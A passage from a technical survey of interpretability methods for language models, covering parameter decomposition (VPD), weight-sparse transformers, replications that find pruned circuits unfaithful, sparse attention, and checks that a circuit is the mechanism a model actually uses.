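Random masks detect this pair, but they can miss many small effects that add up. If half of 100 subcomponents each add 0.05 to the logit and the other half each subtract 0.05, random masks typically shift the total by about 0.14, while removing only the 50 that subtract shifts it by 2.5. VPD uses gradient ascent on the r values to find combinations that increase the KL divergence from the original model, and trains the subcomponents to keep that divergence low.

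Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of a decomposition that passes the joint test. It has a separate piece for every text in the training data, with weights chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text, and each piece is labeled important only on its own text. One leftover piece makes the pieces sum to the original weights. This decomposition scores perfectly when one removes all the "unimportant" pieces together, but it is a lookup table that someone could build without examining the model's weights. It fails the stricter test because leaving a few of the other pieces switched on would ruin the output.

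The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's answer on one prompt and a second set accounts for its answer on another, keeping both sets should still give the right answer on each prompt.

A good decomposition doesn't have to be perfectly robust, however. In a model with superposition, inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. An unrestricted attack could keep only the noise of one sign, as in the example with 100 subcomponents, and change the output even if nothing is wrong with the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the attack, in training by carrying the r values over from one batch of text to the next, and in testing by requiring it to use the same values on every text in a batch. They say they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

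### The five terms of the loss

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance values together, on a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model under the attack's masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
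| Frequency | Importance on many tokens, at a rising rate | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | The squared difference between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The weights look lopsided because the terms are on very different scales.

In the importance term, the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the term at the start and about 0.4 at the end, while an importance of 1 always contributes 1. This growing penalty on small values pushes them to zero.

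The frequency term encourages splitting a subcomponent that serves two unrelated purposes. Suppose one subcomponent is fully important on 400 tokens, 200 for each purpose. Splitting it in two wouldn't lower the importance term, since the total would still be 400. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's total by log₂(1 + total), which gives 400 × 8.65 ≈ 3,459 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 200 × 7.65 ≈ 3,060 for the pair, so splitting reduces this term.

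The last term keeps the subcomponents' sum close to the original matrix. VPD treats any remaining difference as an extra piece with zero importance, so the random and adversarial masks can remove it too.

A single transformer predicts all the importance values from the original model's activations. It has eight layers and a width of 2,048, and its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to analyse. A network that large can encode information about the answer in its choice of which parts to keep, which is another reason not to rely on a test that keeps exactly those parts.

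### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile. They decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the embeddings. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, have an importance above zero at each token position.

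How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on the masks. The last column shows what percentage of its total training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
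| Only those with g above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| g itself used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise in loss of only 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute, because loss falls very slowly late in training. The only comparable figure the researchers found is 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse substitute with 16 million features. VPD's 8–27% covers all the layers but comes from a far smaller model, and the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

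Removing every "unimportant" subcomponent completely does more damage than removing random shares of them. On average, the random masks leave these subcomponents about half on, so together they must still contribute something useful.

The attack does much more damage, and the damage depends on how many steps of gradient ascent it takes:

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
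| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For scale, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the attack makes the model much worse than uniform guessing by removing only parts labelled unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the attack can also push decompositions trained without it below chance, so VPD makes this failure harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. They don't expect or want robustness against unlimited steps, but they think a better attack during training could make decompositions much more robust than this.

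### VPD and transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, the obvious alternative. They trained ordinary transcoders and cross-layer ones, whose features can write to several layers, then replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in loss. VPD raised the loss less at every level of sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer, or the total number of parameters in those units.

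But transcoders are at a disadvantage in this test because they are usually trained to match each layer's output, while VPD is trained on the final output, which is what the test measures. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall lead disappeared. The results then depended on the transcoders' inputs during training. Some always received the original model's activations, some received activations that already contained errors from earlier substitutes, and some replaced only one layer at a time.

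| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders can outperform VPD when the test matches their training, but most of them fail badly otherwise. This suggests that they learn to compensate for a particular pattern of errors as well as to imitate the layers. VPD is less able to do this, because any combination of its subcomponents is a possible setting of the original model's weights, whereas a transcoder is a different network with its own nonlinear units. In the earlier table, keeping only VPD's important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised the loss by just 0.23, yet here changing the MLP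 layers alone raised it more. The two evaluations must therefore have differed in some other way.

VPD has a clearer advantage when capacity increases. Larger transcoders tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. In this comparison, 57% of the features in a transcoder with a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one match in a transcoder eight times larger. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased VPD's capacity eightfold, only 2.7% of the smaller version's subcomponents had multiple matches, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. SPD had appeared to show splitting, but *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, a forum post by VPD's developers, attributes this to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importance values.

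The researchers also tested readability by giving a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the features of ordinarily trained transcoders, provided that the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The subcomponents did better than the features of transcoders trained on the final output.

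VPD was less repeatable than transcoders trained with the usual objective. The researchers ran each method from several random starts and used cosine similarity to match each unit to its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.81 for these transcoders, but about 0.5 for the directions that VPD's subcomponents read and write. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.35–0.44, so training on the final output probably explains part of the difference.

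Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. They may be right, but that would weaken the original case for the method, which was that it finds the model's own units. A claim about a particular subcomponent therefore needs checking in a second run.

### Attention behaviours that involve several heads

Transcoders replace MLP layers, while VPD treats attention matrices like any others. A subcomponent of a query matrix covers all the heads in its layer, with a separate slice of its write direction for each head. If x is the residual stream at the current token and y the stream at an earlier one, both after normalisation, each pair of query and key subcomponents adds

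(v_q · x) × (u_q · u_k) × (v_k · y)

to a head's attention score. The middle factor differs between heads and also depends on the distance between the two tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions. The total score is the sum over all pairs, so a researcher can read off how much each pair contributes.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. In several heads, the two interact most strongly at short distances. One of these heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a conventional analysis would call it the previous-token head. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed that query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no distinguishable effect on this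 behaviour.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Ablating the supposed previous-token head would therefore remove part of at least two behaviours and leave the rest of each in other heads.

A third, more selective example is a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with key subcomponents for "it" and "there", and together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there seems". Most of this interaction happens in one head, with a little in a second. The query subcomponent also responds strongly to the verb in "he was", but its importance there is usually zero because neither key subcomponent is active. The detector sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

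Most attention subcomponents have some weight in every head. VPD does not penalize spreading a subcomponent across heads, so this alone is weak evidence that they compute anything across heads, and the removal experiment is much better evidence.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for this one prediction. They did this once with random and adversarial masks, and once by simply removing whatever the importance values marked as unneeded. The two searches gave circuits of very different sizes:

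| Probability of "her" | 150-part circuit | 6-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Everything else removed by random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Under attack | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The roles of the circuit's six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Two in the first MLP layer detect that "princess" is female, and two in the last attention layer move this information to the word "lost". The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works for "The lady lost her crown".

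In the full model, removing the last attention subcomponent on the first path changes the top prediction to "his". A similar search on "The prince lost his crown" found another six-part circuit, which also predicts "his" when given the princess prompt. The model may therefore default to a male pronoun unless the text indicates otherwise.

The six parts are enough to produce "her", but the attack shows that they are far from a full account. Parts outside the circuit would push towards different answers if other parts didn't suppress them. Searching with random masks alone gave a circuit of 14 parts, which failed just as badly under attack. In the forum post, the developers say that this casts doubt on most circuits that other methods have found, since those methods rarely use an adversary.

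The concern seems justified, but 150 isn't necessarily the right size either. With only one prompt, the attack can fit that prompt's noise, which the researchers tried to prevent in training. They limit the problem by letting the attack control only subcomponents that had some importance on the original prompt. The larger circuit also raises the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000, because the search rewarded a high probability rather than a match with the model's own distribution.

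A second case, on closing angle brackets, gives more direct evidence against simple masking. In the full model, removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents at one position cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from a 158-part circuit, with everything outside the circuit also switched off, left the probability at about 1.000. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015. A researcher using only the simple mask would have concluded that the second attention layer made no difference.

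### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has only one function, changing what it writes should change only that function. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)". They found several subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction u of one of these with a multiple of the direction that raises the logit for "o", to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". This is a rank-one change to a matrix, like the change Astra made in each edited layer of Qwen, but here the read direction came from the decomposition.

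The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank updates to the same matrix, a standard form of fine-tuning called LoRA. With 10 training examples, these updates disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The hand edit needed no training examples, but both methods relied on the decomposition, because the LoRA examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent was important.

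Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case. A small hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, offers some further support. Its author fine-tuned individual subcomponents of the same model and got better results after switching to the one whose label mentioned only German.

### Parts that are nearly always active

Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs for the princess and bracket prompts show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but they don't contain enough information to compute the model's answer. The strengths are estimated from gradients, so they can be far too low where attention saturates. A full explanation would also need to describe how subcomponents interact inside the MLP's nonlinear neurons. The researchers have only begun to study this, and early measurements suggest that most pairs of subcomponents interact little.

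Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. The frequency penalty fixes one known problem with it, and the researchers expect there may be others. Their procedure groups subcomponents into larger mechanisms based only on which ones are important at the same token position, so it would miss a mechanism whose query and key parts are important at different positions, as they often are in attention.

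The developers nevertheless consider the approach more or less ready for larger models, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trains VPD, among other methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

A reader of the forum post raised the more basic objection that VPD looks for parts that matter on only a small share of tokens, while the circuits people most want to understand, such as those behind deception, might be active much of the time. The always-on query subcomponent shows that VPD can find parts that matter on nearly every token, but separating several such parts is harder. If two mechanisms in the same matrix are both needed on every token, the model never uses one without the other, so removal gives no evidence about where to divide them.

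## Training transformers with few nonzero weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a trained model whose individual weights are hard to interpret. Researchers can instead train a model in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and they can read them one by one. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025.

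*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by a member of the team, explains how training with few nonzero weights differs from methods such as transcoders. Those methods make each feature active only occasionally, but it can still connect to any other feature. Zeroing most weights limits the connections, which also rules out the interference weights that make dense models hard to read.

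### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are GPT-2-style transformers, most of them with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code, and each training step had two parts:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.

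A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again later in training. Suppose training keeps only the two largest of a neuron's four weights by magnitude, and the weights are currently 0.50, −0.10, 0 and 0. If the next update changes them to 0.49, −0.06, 0.09 and 0.01, training keeps the first and third weights and sets the other two to zero.

The share of weights kept nonzero starts at 100% and falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, the target is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers also limit activations, so that at most a quarter are nonzero at each point in the network. One matrix stays dense. It records which token tends to follow which, and the model adds its entries directly to the logits, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

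Training with few nonzero weights discourages a model from spreading a concept over many channels, since every extra channel needs extra connections. For a given total size, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and improved text prediction.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. They doubt that anyone will ever train a frontier model this way. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

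### Pruning until the task loss reaches 0.15

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. A node here is a neuron, an attention channel (one number in a head's query, key or value vector), or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. One neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges. These edge counts aren't comparable with those in earlier sections, where an edge was a connection between whole components.

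The search is a form of mask learning:

1. Give every node an on/off switch that applies at all token positions. Replace the activation of any node that is off with its average over the pretraining data.
2. Train the switches to lower the task loss plus a charge for every node kept, using an approximate gradient to get past the on/off step.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the loss is just 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

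They also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits because pruned models are often badly calibrated, but say it is unclear whether this is principled. They tuned the search's settings by running it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes in the full model severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model couldn't compensate.

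However, counting edges favours sparse models. If two circuits have the same number of nodes, the one from the sparse model will usually have fewer edges because most of that model's weights are zero. Counting nodes would show more directly whether the computation had become simpler.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works in three steps:

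1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP layer write to the residual stream. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head looks for the opening quote, using the first signal as its key. It copies the second signal as its value.
3. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double quote, and a negative value with a single quote.

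The head's query is roughly constant because the head always searches for the same thing. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at a constant on ordinary code, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats per token, so the constant preserved most of what the query contributes.

The four main parts of this circuit (two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel) have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which are in the circuit. The researchers are therefore optimistic that someone could trace the circuit from the weights without task prompts. They are less optimistic about their other circuits, whose parts have more connections.

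One circuit needs two attention heads to recall the type of a variable named "current". The first copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its type, such as "set()". When the name appears again, the second head uses it to find that token and retrieve the type.

In a version of this task where the variable's name changes between prompt pairs, activation patching would miss the step that copies the name. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, so swapping activations between them doesn't change the name. Mean ablation removes the name, which is one reason its circuits were more complete.

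### Counting brackets by taking an average

In the bracket task, the model has to end a list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which together mark it as a bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token, so its output is the average of these marks over the text so far. The average serves as a measure of nesting depth.
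3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. The head stays on a default target, called an attention sink, unless the depth is large enough, which turns the average into a yes-or-no answer.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. In this invented example, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Right answer |
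|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the unpruned model made both. It predicted a single bracket on long nested lists, and these mistakes varied with the strength of the depth channel. It also made a mistake when a comment contained unmatched brackets.

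The correct prediction that the model would fail on long lists is much better evidence than a low task loss, because it concerned new inputs and the failure occurred in the intact model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use the same averaging method, but other ways of counting brackets could also become less accurate as lists get longer.

The researchers simplified the circuit by hand to produce this diagram. They removed a layer 3 head that amplifies the depth signal and scaled up the layer 2 signal to compensate. They warn that using rescaling freely could hide superposition, although their checks suggested that this head was redundant.

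### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models take too much compute to replace dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into sparse-model activations and a decoder that converts them back.

Training adds three terms to the usual loss:

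- The encoder and decoder should predict each model's activations accurately from the other's.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over, the final output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

A researcher can then change a channel in the sparse circuit and pass the change through the bridge into the dense model. In a 4-layer sparse model, the researchers pushed the channel that records the type of quote towards its value for a single quote. Passing this change to the dense model made it much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker.

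Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that a readable channel can lead to a direction that controls the dense model's answer. They are not enough to show that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit, since many directions can steer a model.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment and then tested whether the circuits matched what the models did. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories, three of them sparse and one dense, and used three tasks:

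- Pronouns, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
- A simplified version of IOI, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name.
- Choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. The three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks. On the third task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the smaller circuits on the first two tasks can't just be an effect of counting edges.

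Pruning found a circuit even for a nonsensical version of the pronoun task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

Learning this rule would not have helped the model in training, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else. This was probably easier because the model already distinguishes male from female names, and the circuit only had to connect that distinction to two odd words. The nonsense circuit is three times the size of the real one, which is mildly reassuring, but a researcher who found a 30-node circuit for an unfamiliar task would have no other circuit to compare it with.

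Drori also compared how the same parts behaved before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit kept none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. The circuit therefore left out the selective attention that the full model uses to locate the name.

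Individual nodes also changed roles. In the pruned model, one node in a question-mark circuit had an activation that was negative on questions and close to zero elsewhere, so it looked like a question detector. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question, so a label based only on the pruned model would have been wrong.

### Same-gender prompts

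In the simplified IOI prompts that Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. Two rules therefore gave the same answers:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |

Only prompts where both people have the same gender, like the last one, distinguish the rules. The full model got 81% of these right and 89% of the opposite-gender prompts right, so it must mostly have been matching the first name.

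Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, as the second rule would. Others behaved more like the full model. Every run used the same settings, so the random start alone could determine which rule a researcher found.

Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably fix this case, but knowing which prompts to add requires some idea of the wrong rule. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit has stronger support than these circuits because they used it to predict mistakes that they then found in the full model.

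### How layer normalisation lets a small circuit cheat

Layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size, causes part of self-repair. Drori suspected that it also makes pruned circuits look better than they are.

Suppose many nodes in the full model each write a little in the direction that raises the right answer, for a total of 10, while the rest of the stream has a length of 40 in other directions. Pruning removes most of both. With invented numbers:

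| | Right-answer direction | Other directions | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 40 | 41.2 | 0.24 |
| Pruned model | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| Pruned model with the full model's scale | 2 | 3 | 41.2 | 0.05 |

The pruned model writes only a fifth as much in the right direction as the unpruned model, but ends up with more than twice the signal because little else is left. A few nodes can therefore appear to do what normally takes many.

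To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch, saved the numbers it divided by, and reused them in the pruned model. As expected, circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On same-gender prompts, freezing these numbers made circuits generalise better in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024. Drori found this difference surprising and suggests that it might come from the pruning settings, which were tuned separately for each model.

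Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found a similar problem in image classifiers and used a gentler fix, in which the pruned model divides by the larger of its own scale and the full model's. Zhang scored how well circuits agreed with their models, with 0 as chance and 1 as perfect agreement. Without the fix, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for circuits in the dense classifier, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 for circuits in a classifier with 90% of its weights removed. A comparison that ignored layer normalisation could therefore have made circuits in the sparse classifier look smaller than they were.

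### What the replication counts against

Drori concludes that the results show a flaw in the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. Drori would want a good measure of faithfulness and a pruning method that satisfies it before checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

The replication also used a slightly different pruning method. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their averages, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks averages might have been more faithful, although they would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". The nonsense task is therefore strong evidence against pruning with zeros, but weaker evidence against the circuits Gao and colleagues published.

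One commenter on the post was surprised by the result for zeros, having generally found the opposite. Another had seen similar cheating in circuits from parameter decomposition and recommended adversarial removals, as in VPD, which would also remove the need to freeze the layer normalisation.

Drori tried measuring a circuit's faithfulness by the share of the full model's 20 most important nodes that it contained. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and may only have kept the activations in their normal range, so Drori didn't trust the measure.

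### Sparse weights with no simpler circuits

Sparsity alone doesn't seem to make circuits use a smaller share of a model's nodes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, fine-tuned it to recover some of its accuracy, and found circuits for 100 kinds of image. These circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as the dense classifier's circuits, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. They used 15.6–15.9% of the nodes, while the dense classifier's circuits used 15.0%.

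Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around those weights, while pruning after dense training only removes weights from a computation that is already organised. This remains a guess because the experiment didn't include a classifier trained with sparse weights. Zhang's models were also much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get sparse connections from an existing model by approximating each weight matrix W as a product AB, where both A and B are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, much like a rank-one subcomponent with most of its entries set to zero.

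They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way, fine-tuned the nonzero values, and compared this factored model with a model trained from scratch with sparse weights. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights and nearly the same loss, 3.44 and 3.45. The factored model needed 21 million tokens of text, while training from scratch took 2.9 billion.

The two models did about equally well on two circuit tasks, but on IOI and docstring completion, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance and sometimes improved it. Two features of the study limit how much this result counts against sparse training. First, that model kept about a third of its weights, hundreds of times the share in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Second, Yan and colleagues chose the circuits by ranking units with a gradient estimate, and Gao and colleagues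 had found that such rankings give much larger circuits than learned switches do.

### Reading one weight at a time

Removing only one weight from an otherwise intact model avoids the problems with pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this with sparse and dense models, including those that Gao and colleagues and Drori had released. They set sampled MLP weights to zero one at a time, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those places with a short Python function, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

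To test a description of a weight, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it in those places leaves a rise of 0.0002, the description accounts for 80% of the effect. In a second test, they restored the weight only where the description did not apply, which should undo little of the rise. A description passed if restoring the weight undid at least 75% of the rise in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and if the description applied to no more than half of all tokens.

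| Model | Passed on one new set of text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The dense models' scores fell to almost nothing under repeated testing, so most of their apparent successes were luck. Part of the gap may exist because single weights in the dense models rarely had a large effect, and small effects are hard to measure.

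Descriptions of individual weights can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The descriptions of those weights included separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some may have a clear purpose that a short function of nearby tokens can't express. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Changing the language model that wrote them changed the results by up to 30 percentage points, but didn't change the order of the four models.

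### Sparse neurons and sparse attention

Researchers can also limit which parts of a model are active while leaving the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability.

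The circuit wasn't complete, because removing those 11 neurons still left 20% of that probability. Across 15 other prompts, 14 circuits reached the 95% mark within 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. Korznikov and colleagues counted only neurons and left all the attention heads running, so this median can't be compared directly with the 12 nodes for closing a string.

Attention is the target of Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a paper from December 2025. Their method starts from an existing model, which makes it far cheaper than training a sparse one from scratch. Each head normally gives every earlier token some attention, however small. They add a switch for each pair of tokens:

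A = 1 with probability σ(q · k), and 0 otherwise

Here q is the query at the current token, k is the key at the earlier one, and σ is the sigmoid function. The head multiplies its usual attention by A, so a switch at 0 blocks that connection completely. Further training minimises the expected number of open connections, subject to a limit on the model's loss. The pressure to close connections increases when the loss is under the limit and eases when it is over.

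GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50, compared with 3.48 before. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 before. In GPT-2, each head averages much less than one connection per token, so most heads pass on nothing most of the time.

Circuits became smaller as well. In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue a string of letters it had already seen once. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by the effect of patching each one, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. The original model needed 61 heads, while the sparse one needed 9. Most of the 9 clearly attended to the letter to be copied, a fixed distance back. On IOI and similar tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections.

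The figure of 61 may be too high for the original model, because rankings based on single patches can miss backup heads and so make circuits larger than necessary. The weights inside each head also remain dense, so the method shows which tokens exchange information more clearly than it shows what the information is. The 9 heads belong to a model that has had further training, and although its loss is almost the same as that of the original GPT-2 small, it may copy letters differently.

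## Checking that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses

Patching, learned masks and training with few weights can all produce a small circuit with a high score, and some of those circuits turned out to work differently from the full model. A high score with everything else ablated is therefore only the first of several checks:

| Check | Procedure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The answer weakens or disappears |
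| Necessity | Ablate the circuit and keep the rest | The model still gives the answer |
| Minimality | Remove the circuit's parts one at a time | Some removals change nothing |
| Comparison with chance | Test random circuits of the same size | They do as well as the proposed one |
| Prediction | Use the circuit to predict what the full model does on new kinds of prompt | The model answers differently, or makes different mistakes |

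### Passing the first check and failing the second

Take the earlier three-part example again, with heads as the parts. Either A or B is enough to supply 2.5 of the logit difference of 3.0, and C supplies the rest. One search proposes A and C as the circuit, and another proposes all three heads:

| Proposed circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Parts that one can remove without loss |
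|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3.0 | 2.5 | None |
| A, B and C | 3.0 | 0 | Either A or B |

The circuit containing only A and C preserves 100% of the logit difference, so it passes the sufficiency check. But removing A and C from the model still leaves 83% of the logit difference, because B compensates. Adding B to the circuit fixes this, but then A and B each look unnecessary. No circuit in this model passes all of the first three checks.

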